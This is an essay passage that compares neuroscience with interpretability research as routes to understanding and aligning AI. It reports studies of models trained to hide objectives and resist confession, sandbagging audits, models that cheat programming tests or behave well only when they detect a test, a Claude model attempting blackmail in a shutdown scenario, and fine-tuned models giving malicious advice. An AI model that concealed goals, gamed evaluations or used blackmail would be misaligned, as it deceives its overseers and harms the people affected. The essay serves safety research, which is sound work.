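Researchers can keep only a fraction *q* of the change that extra training made to each of a model's weights. With *q* = 0.5, a weight of 0.20 in the base model and 0.30 in the trained one becomes 0.25. By lowering *q*, they can gradually weaken the behaviour that the training produced and recover some of the abilities it damaged. Neuroscientists can change a brain's connections through training or drugs, but they cannot set billions of synapses to chosen strengths or restore the old strengths afterwards.

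In input optimisation, the researcher leaves the network alone and searches for the input that most excites a chosen unit. She starts with random noise and changes each pixel *x* a little at a time, in the direction that raises the unit's activation *a*:

Δ*x* = *η* · ∂*a*/∂*x*

Researchers can optimise a picture to activate a particular unit, using the same kind of calculation as training but changing the picture instead of the weights. Suppose a unit responds to photographs of dogs. It may detect a whole head, or only an ear or some fur. If the optimised picture contains a complete dog's head with eyes and ears in the right places, the unit responds to the arrangement. If it contains only an eye, the unit probably responds to eyes. Olah says this helps with hypotheses that nobody has thought of, because the researcher doesn't have to list the candidates in advance. He cautions that the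 constraints researchers impose to keep the pictures legible affect what appears.

No one can calculate the gradient of a living neuron's activation with respect to its input (∂*a*/∂*x*). Neuroscientists therefore train a network to predict the neuron's responses, optimise a picture to increase the predicted response, and show the picture to the animal. Olah finds this work very interesting but doubts that it establishes cause as well as optimising directly on an artificial neuron does. The picture may contain details that raise the network's prediction without affecting the neuron.

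### What identical copies add

The effect of an alteration on a subject's honesty is the difference between its honesty with the alteration and its honesty without it, but nobody can observe a person or an animal in both conditions at once. With a network, a researcher can copy the file, alter one copy, and run both on the same input with the same random numbers. Any difference in the output then comes from the alteration, apart from the rounding differences mentioned earlier.

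Without copies, experimenters compare groups. If individuals vary with a standard deviation *σ* and the true effect is *δ*, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting it requires

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

subjects in each group. For an effect half as large as the standard deviation, that is 63 animals per group. Two copies of a network measure the effect on a given input exactly, though the researcher still has to try many inputs to learn how general it is.

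Neuroscientists can use fewer animals by comparing each one with itself. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes alternating normal sessions with sessions under a temporary drug, because monkeys begin with different biases and strategies and drift over time. But each monkey remembers the earlier sessions. Slonina and colleagues warn that an animal may feel the cooling or see the laser light used to perturb its brain, and learn which trials are unusual. If the experimenter rewards correct answers on those trials, the animal can learn another way to do the task, but if she rewards them differently, it may change its strategy. Using a language model doesn't change its weights, so every conversation starts from the same state unless someone has given the model a memory of past ones.

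Copies also let laboratories work on the same units. Olah and his collaborators can all study unit 447 in layer 4c of the image network InceptionV1, which detects cars, and anyone who doubts this can download the network and check. A neuroscientist usually can't show an interesting neuron to a rival laboratory, and she will soon lose access to it herself because probes can't stay in place indefinitely, animals die, human volunteers leave, and neurons change. Worm biologists come closest to sharing neurons, since each of a worm's 302 neurons has a name and a counterpart in other worms, but the connections vary from worm to worm.

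Finally, a developer can train a network again with one thing changed, but a psychologist who suspects that one lesson made a child honest can't raise the same child again without it. Lindsay compares interventions during training to experiments on an animal's development. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used retraining to study model organisms, which in alignment are networks deliberately trained to have a known flaw. They gave small language models harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a preference for Italian food. They trained each quirk in by seven methods and adjusted the training until the versions showed it about equally often. Tools for reading the models' internals still found the quirk far more easily in some versions than in others. To check whether this was due to chance, they retrained the cake models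 with the data in two other orders, and the results hardly changed.

### The blind audits

Once researchers can plant a flaw in a model, they can test whether other people can find it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). They gave a language model the hidden objective of getting high scores from its reward model, the system that scores its answers during training. They trained the model on documents that described this behaviour, then trained it further to conceal the objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective.

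One tool in that study was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into features people can more easily interpret. Another was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to conceal information when it answers as the assistant may still reveal it when it writes as the user.

People who have learned the answer in such a contest can't take part again, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include deferring to users who are wrong, showing a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the models in two ways not to confess. The agent questioned a model, sometimes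 with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses. It made 16 attempts for each model with each of 13 combinations of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits. In every attempt, the model started with no memory of the earlier ones.

Using only ordinary conversation, the agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% by having the model continue raw text instead of chatting, with a helper model supplying many different openings. Tools that read or altered activations did worse than this. They increased the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the models easiest to audit, but slightly reduced it for the models with stronger training against confession. Steering toward honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

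These results are evidence against the expectation that full access to a model's internals will immediately expose a hidden flaw. Some of the failures were the agent's mistakes. In one model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The more successful tools also depended on control that nobody has over a person. The experimenters restarted the model as often as they liked, wrote the beginnings of its answers, and had it speak as the other party in the conversation.

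Human auditors did poorly in another contest, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A team tried to tell which of five models were hiding their abilities. It judged one model correctly at first, and two later when it had more methods available.

Nobody can run an audit like this on brains. Experimenters would have to give a person a secret aim, confirm that it had taken hold, and train the person to conceal it, which would be unethical. They would then have to give several teams the same person in the same state, with no memory of the previous teams' questions, which is biologically impossible. Animal researchers can change a preference they created. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes animals that had learned to prefer a place where they received cocaine. Researchers had tagged the 6% of cells in one part of the hippocampus, a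 region important for memory, that were active in that place. When they silenced those cells with light, other, previously quiet cells became active, and the animals lost the preference. Like Marks and colleagues, the researchers knew the right answer, but they couldn't give identical animals to four teams, and the animals weren't hiding anything.

Alignment researchers can't measure how often an auditing method misses a flaw or reports one that isn't there unless they already know which flaws the model has. They will need those error rates before they can trust an audit that finds no flaws in a real model.

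### When the results mislead

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training on one behaviour tends to alter a small, readable part of a model, while a natural flaw might be more spread out. Szablewski and colleagues tested a similar case by mixing the data for a quirk into one of the model's original training stages instead of adding it afterwards. The resulting models were often among the hardest to read. Quirks that a model picked up by training on the answers of another quirky model were also hard to find. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, detected these 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for directly trained quirks.

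A model organism damaged by its training can also make an interpretability tool look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues examined 80 published model organisms and found this kind of damage. The models' written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original model's, and the quality of their conversation had dropped by about 14%. When the team retrained the models by a gentler method, one interpretability tool improved most on those that had recovered the most ability. Researchers therefore can't correct for artificial flaws by discounting every success rate by the same amount.

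An intervention can also put a network into a state that it never enters on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a network's natural activations for some category fill a disc of radius *r* centred on the origin. A researcher takes an activation on the top edge, (0, *r*), and replaces its first coordinate with that of an activation on the right edge, (*r*, 0). The patched activation, (*r*, *r*), lies √(*r*² + *r*²) ≈ 1.41*r* from the centre, outside the disc, even though both original activations were natural.

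Grant and colleagues found that three popular intervention methods can push real networks into unnatural internal states. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But an unnatural state can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, and the output may then support the researcher's hypothesis for the wrong reason. The same problem can arise in a brain when a laser makes a group of neurons fire together in a way they never would naturally. In an artificial network, however, the researcher can record millions of natural activations and measure how far the patched state is from them.

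A model can recognise a test even if researchers wipe its memory between runs, because each fresh copy can notice the same clues in the prompt. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can tell when someone is evaluating them and behave differently as a result. But a researcher can remove the clues one at a time and rerun the test on a fresh copy, which would not work on a person who had already realised it was a test.

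All copies of a network come from a single training run, so a thousand experiments on them are still experiments on one subject, and the results may not hold for other networks. Szablewski and colleagues found that reordering the data made little difference, but they tested this on only one quirk. Switching to a different base model sometimes changed which training methods gave the most readable results. Researchers who want a general law about networks therefore have to train and test many of them. This matters much less for an audit of a particular model, because everyone who uses that release uses the same weights. When the company trains a successor, the auditors will have to repeat their experiments, though they can reuse much of the code.

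## Whether complete access produces understanding

Premise 3 is that access of this kind produces understanding. People use "understanding" for at least three abilities: predicting what a system will do, controlling what it does, and explaining briefly and correctly how it does it. A researcher can have one without the others. Anyone with a copy of a network can perfectly predict its output on a given input by running the copy, without learning why the network produces that output. A researcher can steer a model's behaviour without knowing how the model produces it. Geologists can explain how an earthquake happens but can't predict or prevent one.

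With complete access to a network, researchers can predict its output with little effort, but only for inputs they think to try. Alignment researchers are concerned with untested situations, where a short account of the mechanism is the most valuable kind of understanding. Premise 3 is most doubtful for this kind of understanding.

### A chip with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers already understood. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and Atari's games console. Another team had photographed the chip's silicon, traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors and used them to build a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space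 Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they only observed them starting up.

A transistor follows a simple, known rule, so the wiring was enough to predict everything the chip did. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether neuroscience's methods would also lead to the explanation of the chip that engineering students learn. In that explanation, the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. One of these parts adds numbers held in small stores called registers. The adder is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors.

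The chip's equivalent of a lesion study forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Forcing on any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, any of another 200 stopped two, and any of another 186 stopped only one. The rest made no difference. No transistor is specialised for a single game such as Donkey Kong, though a neuroscientist with these results might conclude that some are. Each of the 186 does a small job, such as part of an addition, that only one game needed while starting up. The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but this wasn't enough to work out what those transistors do.

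The other methods also found real patterns in the data:

| Method | What it found | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several distinct "types" around three of the registers | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Tuning curves, which plot how often a transistor switches on against the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors strongly preferred certain brightness levels | The five examples had no direct role in setting brightness; the tuning probably reflected different stages of the game |
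| Correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs were nearly independent, but the whole group was coordinated, as in real neurons | Very simple interactions produced the same statistics |
| Average activity of each region | Rhythms that differed by region and resembled brain signals | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where results collect, but in Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction | Activity in one region can help predict another's without causing it |
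| Summarising all 3,510 transistors by six shared patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | The matches were real but explained little about how the chip processes information |

This is strong evidence against the idea that complete data leads to understanding by itself, but weaker evidence about what a determined researcher could learn from a brain or a network. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from processors, since a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and evolved systems differ in design from engineered ones. They also call their use of the methods naive. They suggest that lesions would have taught them much more if they had controlled the chip's code and made it repeat a single operation. Network researchers have the control that such experiments need. A better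 theory would also have helped, because someone who suspected that the chip contained adders could have looked for them.

### Networks as a test of the tools

Lindsay concludes that recording technology "was never the only bottleneck" in neuroscience, because the tools of analysis may be inadequate too. She wants neuroscientists to test those tools on artificial networks, which she thinks make a better test than a chip. Their units behave much like simplified neurons, and many work in parallel. Networks trained to recognise objects also predict activity in the primate visual cortex fairly well. Most of the assumptions behind the tools therefore hold in a network. Exceptions include the assumptions behind methods for studying brain rhythms or random variation between trials, since most networks have neither.

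Lindsay also sees an advantage in not knowing beforehand how a trained network works. Analysts who already know the answer, as Jonas and Kording did, may be guided by it without noticing. They may also prefer tools that find the kind of mechanism they expect. With no known answer to check against, she would judge a tool by whether it leads to predictions that experiments confirm.

Suppose a network classifies handwritten digits in images that contain different kinds of visual noise. An analysis splits one layer's activity into components that vary with the digit and components that vary with the noise. If the split is correct, deleting the noise components should make the network better at recognising digits, and a researcher can test this immediately. Lindsay ranks the possible outcomes of using a tool from worst to best: results that nobody can interpret, results that offer some intuition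 but suggest no experiment, results that lead to a clear experiment, and results that the experiment confirms.

Neuroscientists have long assumed that neurons with a strong preference for one stimulus are important for processing it. Several studies that Lindsay cites tested this assumption in artificial neural networks and found that such selectivity mattered much less than expected. Strong selectivity was sometimes associated with worse performance.

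Lindsay accepts that a satisfying description of a trained network may not exist, though she expects researchers to find at least one that is shorter than a list of every weight and activation. Her argument supports a weaker version of premise 3, in which access lets researchers test explanations and discard the wrong ones, but they still have to come up with the explanations themselves.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

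Some units of a network seem to represent a single concept, but many respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the dense packing of concepts mentioned earlier, which works because only a few concepts are relevant at any moment.

Suppose a layer has two units but has to keep track of three concepts. Training can give each concept its own direction, with the three directions spaced evenly around a circle:

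*d*₁ = (1, 0),  *d*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  *d*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only the first concept is present, the activations are (1, 0). To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the activations by the numbers in that concept's direction, adds the results and sets any negative total to zero. The first concept scores 1. The other two score −0.5, which becomes 0, so all three scores are correct. If the first two concepts occur together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and each of those concepts scores about 0.5 instead of 1. This interference does little harm if the two rarely occur together. But a researcher who looks only at the first unit will see it change for all three concepts and can't give it a single meaning.

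A sparse autoencoder, one of the tools in the first blind audit, tries to recover the original directions. It approximates a layer's activations *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, with few *f*ᵢ above zero

Here *b* is a constant, each *d*ᵢ is a direction, and *f*ᵢ is the strength of that direction on the current input. Researchers call these directions features, and an autoencoder usually has many more of them than the layer has units. In the simplest version, training minimises

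‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ

where *x̂* is the rebuilt version of *x*. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises the use of many features, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Nobody has to specify the concepts beforehand. Researchers work out what a feature means afterwards, usually from the texts that activate it most. Training rewards features that rebuild the activations economically, however, and these may not be the ones that the network uses.

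In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. This feature affected the model's behaviour. When the researchers fixed it at a high value, the model kept bringing up the bridge and even described itself as the bridge.

But the rebuilt activations leave a lot out. In 2024 OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the original activations with the rebuilt ones, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. An explanation based only on those features would miss much of what made GPT-4 better than the weaker model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, discusses this loss and more basic difficulties. Researchers disagree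 about what a feature is, larger autoencoders tend to split one feature into several narrower ones, and there are few reliable ways to check an explanation.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. In results published in March 2025, linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples of a model's activations, did better than the autoencoders, especially on kinds of request that the probes' training hadn't covered. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The comparison favoured probes in that the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect, whereas an autoencoder should be most useful when an auditor doesn't know what to look for. Still, if the autoencoders' features had closely matched the model's own concepts,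 they should have done well on this task too.

By December 2025 the team had moved away from the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. It recommended choosing problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, trying the simplest method first, and measuring progress on tasks with a checkable result. Of the three abilities, the team put less weight on complete accounts of mechanisms and more on useful prediction and control.

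Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained in May 2025 why he doesn't expect interpretability to detect deceptive AI reliably. Current tools leave part of every activation unexplained, and that part could contain the evidence of deception. Even an auditor who searches every known feature can't be sure she has recognised all the relevant ones. A very capable system might also learn to represent its plans in ways the tools miss. These problems remain even when the auditor has access to every number in the model. Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth doing, but as one safeguard among several.

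### A workspace in language models

The strongest recent evidence for premise 3 draws on global workspace theory, a theory from brain research that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. The theory holds that the brain contains many specialised processes that work separately and unconsciously. A person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. She can then report it, keep it in mind and reason with it. The workspace holds little at once, and routine activities such as keeping one's balance carry on without it.

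Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with what a model is in a position to say. For each layer *ℓ* they computed

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*)

Here *h*(*ℓ*, *t*) is the list of activations at layer *ℓ* and position *t* in a text, and *h*(final, *t*′) is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first list shifts the second. The method, called the Jacobian lens, averages this derivative over positions and over a thousand texts, so that the result, *J*_ℓ, reflects what an activation generally prepares the model to output, regardless of its use in any one text. To read a layer, the lens multiplies the layer's activations by *J*_ℓ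 and then applies the model's own final step for scoring words. This produces a ranked list of the words that the activations tend to make the model output, now or later.

The lists often contained words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers measured how strongly the activations pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two values and left everything else alone. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, swaps like this produced the answer that matched the new intermediate step 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

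Another test exchanged the answers themselves, to rule out the possibility that the "spider" direction simply contained some "8". Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect at earlier layers than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had computed the number of legs.

They also tested whether these directions had a special role or were just one of many places where the model stored the concept. They built a fuller representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into the part along a few lens directions and the remainder. The lens part accounted for roughly 10 to 15% of the variation, yet swapping it alone changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when they kept the new concept from re-entering the lens directions in later layers.

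Workspace theory also predicts which tasks should not need the workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens directions. When asked to identify the passage's language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a range of layers. With the widest range, the model scored close to zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step, but it classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. These results belong near the top of Lindsay's scale because the theory made predictions that could have failed and the experiments largely supported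 them.

In a separate test of whether the same exchange would work for many different questions about a concept, only 76 of 192 attempts succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. Failures were most common when the lens had barely detected the original concept, as with small numbers. The lens can only identify concepts that correspond to single tokens, it doesn't show how the concepts in a list relate to one another, and some lists make no sense to human readers. Gurnee and colleagues have found part of the mechanism and have a good deal of control over it, but they don't yet know what causes a concept to enter the workspace.

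The most interesting experiment for alignment used a test in which Claude reads a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. The lens showed words such as "leverage", but also "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for words that suggested a test, the model described the situation as a test in its reasoning in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test, which an auditor would have found hard to establish from its answers alone.

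The researchers don't claim that watching the workspace is enough to catch a dangerous model. A model that had practised a bad behaviour often enough might carry it out automatically, the way it continued the Spanish passage. The evidence also comes mostly from a company studying its own closed models, although Nanda has replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

Neuroscience deserves some of the credit, because the theory came from decades of work on human brains and guided the researchers' search, much as the idea of an adder could have guided Jonas and Kording. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, leading developers of the brain version of the theory, write that exchanging the contents of a workspace "remains a dream for neuroscientists". In their first draft, they pointed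 out that nobody had shown an equivalent of ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing way in which information enters the human workspace. Anthropic's team added a test before publication. They blended the inputs for two countries in varying proportions within sentences such as one about where somebody's sister wanted to travel. The activations followed the blend smoothly in the early layers, but from a little over a third of the way through the model they switched sharply to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache had discussed the draft with the team in late May and early June, and the company's own summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), is dated 6 July.

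This case supports studying networks over brains, but it also shows that network researchers may need ideas from outside their field. The theory already existed, so using it didn't require new experiments on brains. If network researchers run out of such ideas, further work on brains could become more worthwhile.

### Where the difficulty lies

Two arguments for optimism suggest that neural networks only look especially hard to understand. One is a thought experiment in which an alien gives researchers some AI agents, some about as capable as a rat and others as capable as a person. Each agent is unique, and nobody can copy, pause or restart it. The researchers can insert at most ten electrodes into each one, and the electrodes are much larger than the circuits they touch. They have a few decades to study the agents with 1960s technology. Most people would expect them to learn very little.

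But neuroscientists studied brains under roughly these conditions. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found that an electric current in certain regions of a rat's brain acts as a reward, and Robert Heath reported similar results in people ten years later. Brains did not evolve to be understood by scientists. The optimist argues that if researchers could still learn this much with such poor access, then capable systems don't have to be unreadable, and people who set out to build readable ones should be able to make them easier to understand than brains.

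Olds and Milner made a real discovery, but it was mostly about control. They learned where to apply a current and what the rat would do to get more of it, but not how the brain computes value. If developers learned only this much about an AI system, they might be able to influence it, but they wouldn't know what it would pursue in a new situation.

The other argument, from *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, is that models like GPT-4 are hard to read because of how much they represent, not because they are built from matrices. 1a3orn is replying to critics of deep learning, who often complain about its "giant inscrutable matrices", the huge blocks of numbers that hold the weights, and want researchers to build AI from more transparent parts. People write about almost everything, real and imagined, so a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 has to represent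 an enormous amount about the world. Any other system that predicted text equally well would have to represent it too, and 1a3orn expects that researchers would find it just as hard to read at first. Researchers have sometimes worked out a network's whole procedure when it has learned something narrow.

The essay adds that, of all the designs known to produce general intelligence, matrix calculations are the easiest to study. They proceed in fixed steps, while neurons fire at irregular times. 1a3orn compares today's researchers to an astronomer in 1600 who gives up on Tycho Brahe's long tables of planetary positions as inscrutable, though Kepler later found his laws in them.

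Nobody has tested the main claim, which would require building a system that matches modern language models without large trained matrices. The essay also concedes that if no easier design exists, this may be bad news, because the matrices would remain just as hard to read. Either way, the argument favors studying networks over brains. A human brain has learned about the same world, so if what a system has learned causes most of the difficulty, brains have the same difficulty and researchers have much poorer access to them.

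A defender of neuroscience can object that structure also matters, and that the brain's specialised regions are in similar places in different individuals. Most pairs of neurons have no direct connection, and widespread activity uses energy, so related processing tends to stay close together. This would explain why Olds and Milner learned so much from a few crude electrodes, and why other laboratories could find the same effect in other animals. A network is under little pressure to keep related things together, and superposition spreads each concept over many units. On this view, a single measurement of a brain is easier to interpret than a single measurement of a network, and the early successes of neuroscience don't show that networks will be easy to understand.

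This explains the reward experiments well, but it may not extend to finer questions. Jonas and Kording say that the apparent division of the brain into modules "may well be an illusion", since careful studies of single areas have found neurons that respond in very different ways. The 6502 chip they studied has clearly separate modules in known places, and every 6502 has the same layout, yet their methods still didn't explain how it works. Modules and similarity between individuals make it easier to find where something happens, but they don't explain how it happens.

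It is also unclear how much the brain avoids superposition. Claude's workspace consists of directions in the same units that handle everything else. Dehaene and colleagues think evolution probably produced dedicated cells for the brain's workspace, large neurons with long fibres that reach across the brain. But they also cite recent recordings from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which hint that brains may use overlapping patterns too. If so, neuroscientists will also have to separate the concepts, with recordings from only a small fraction of the neurons involved.

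## What an insight costs in each field

Premise 4 is about the cost of a correct finding. This isn't the same as the price of an experiment, because most experiments teach nobody anything new. Let *c* be the cost of one experiment and *p* the chance that it yields a correct new result. On average, a laboratory has to run 1/*p* experiments to get one such result, so

cost per correct finding = *c* / *p*

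In the first section, this quantity was *c*_N for networks and *c*_B for brains. Dividing it by *v*, the finding's value to alignment, gives the cost per unit of value, *c* / (*pv*).

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a network experiment costs $1,000 and has a 2% chance of success, while a brain experiment costs $500,000 and has a 10% chance. Then

networks: $1,000 / 0.02 = $50,000 per correct finding
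brains: $500,000 / 0.1 = $5,000,000 per correct finding

The network experiment is 500 times cheaper than the brain experiment but less likely to succeed, which reduces its cost advantage per finding to the factor of 100 assumed in the first section. To break even, a brain finding must therefore be worth 100 times as much as a network finding.

In an online discussion, one defender of studying humans claimed that understanding the mechanisms behind human alignment would be 1,000 times more informative than other methods. If so, studying brains would win by a factor of ten at these prices. The claim depends on humans being the only known case of a general intelligence with robust values, and nobody has measured *v* for either field.

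Real values of *c* and *p* are also hard to find. Papers rarely include the cost of the work, and most failed experiments go unreported. The best available substitute is to compare what two successful lines of work required.

### Emergent misalignment in networks

Developers often fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. In what researchers call emergent misalignment, the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code and even advocated enslaving humans.

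By June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI and found part of its cause (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health and car maintenance. When they asked a model fine-tuned only on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared in models without safety training and models that learned only from rewards for wrong answers.

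"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" investigates why fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice makes it misaligned more broadly. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and compared each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning. They shortlisted 1,000 features with large increases, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest responds to the speech of morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers. They think the model learns to imitate many characters in its original training, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen a villain character, because villains give bad advice, and the villain's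 other habits would come with it.

The damage was easy to reverse. Training the model for 35 steps reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1% when the data was secure code and 0.5% when it was correct health advice. The feature could also serve as an early warning. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which tests of the model's behaviour detected no problem. Wang and colleagues call this a relatively easy case, because they already knew which misbehaviour to look for and could compare the model just before and just after a brief training run.

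Other groups could repeat the work on models they had downloaded. Turner and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion weights. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated both the finding and the search for features in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026). Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice made 17 to 35% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning on good advice had almost no effect. Steering a single feature in one model raised the rate to 62%, but steering randomly chosen features barely changed it.

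The researchers also tested whether ordinary human writing could misalign a model. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents didn't reliably misalign a model, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. Removing text about villains from training data may therefore not be enough to prevent misalignment.

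### Social need in mice

A useful comparison from brain research is the search for the neurons that make a lonely mouse seek company, described in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman et al., 2025). Like the OpenAI team, the researchers looked for an internal cause of a broad change in behaviour and then turned it up and down. They worked on the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps regulate hunger, thirst and sleep.

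Researchers separated female mice from their sisters for up to five days. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more contact it sought when they met again. Miniature microscopes on the animals' heads showed that some neurons were active in isolation and became less active on reunion, while others did the opposite. When the researchers used light to activate the isolation neurons in mice that had company, the mice became more sociable. They also avoided the chamber where this happened, so the activation was probably unpleasant. Silencing the same neurons in isolated mice made them less eager for contact. The reunion neurons connect directly to the isolation neurons and probably inhibit them.

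Touch turned out to be important. Isolated mice sought less contact with other mice after running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft fabric, but not after running through a bare plastic tunnel. The Transmitter quotes Steve Chang, a Yale neuroscientist who was not involved in the work: "People thought there must be something like this, but no one had found it."

Most of these steps were slow. The researchers crossed one line of mice with their main strain for more than nine generations, which takes over 20 months at about ten weeks per generation, though other work can continue in the meantime. To record from neurons, they injected a virus carrying the gene for a glowing protein, then lowered a lens nearly five millimetres into the brain at one millimetre every ten minutes. They then waited four to five weeks for the protein to build up and the view to clear. Afterwards, they checked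 each lens's position in the brain tissue and discarded the recordings if the lens had missed its target.

Ding Liu, a postdoctoral researcher, led the study, and the US National Institutes of Health paid for part of it, according to Harvard Gazette's *Food, water — and a friendly face* (2025). Harvard Magazine's *Social Interaction and Human Health* (2024) reports that his laboratory had begun the work a few years before the COVID-19 pandemic. Tan-Yang Autism Center's *Hypothalamic Circuit Control of Instinctive Social Need* (2023) announced the first public version, the preprint *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis*, in May 2023. The preprint already described both groups of neurons.

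| | Emergent misalignment | Social need in mice |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Finding in February 2025; internal features and reversal by June 2025 | Start a few years before 2020; preprint in May 2023; journal article in February 2025 |
| Staff | Nine authors on the OpenAI paper, four on the Bonn paper | 18 authors |
| Equipment | Computer chips, a model and a sparse autoencoder | Miniature microscopes, implanted lenses and optical fibres, engineered viruses, specially bred mice |
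| Preparing one subject | About 340 weight updates in the Bonn experiments | Four to seven weeks from surgery to testing |
| Replication | Several groups, on different models | Several batches of mice and a second strain, within the same study |

This pair illustrates the difference in cost but doesn't measure the ratio, since neither team published a budget. Both projects succeeded, so they can't be used to estimate *p*. The OpenAI team started with someone else's discovery and a model that had already been expensive to train, whereas the mouse team had to make its own discovery. The mouse study also wasn't meant to help alignment, and a neuroscience project that was might use cheaper methods or produce more valuable results. But no plausible change of method would let a neuroscientist test 1,000 candidate causes one at a time in the same animal, as the OpenAI team did in GPT-4o.

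### Time as a cost

An alignment finding is worth much less if it arrives after the systems it was meant to make safe. If *s* is the chance that it arrives in time, the cost per useful finding becomes *c* / (*ps*), so a project with an even chance of being too late costs twice as much per useful finding as it would if it were certain to be on time.

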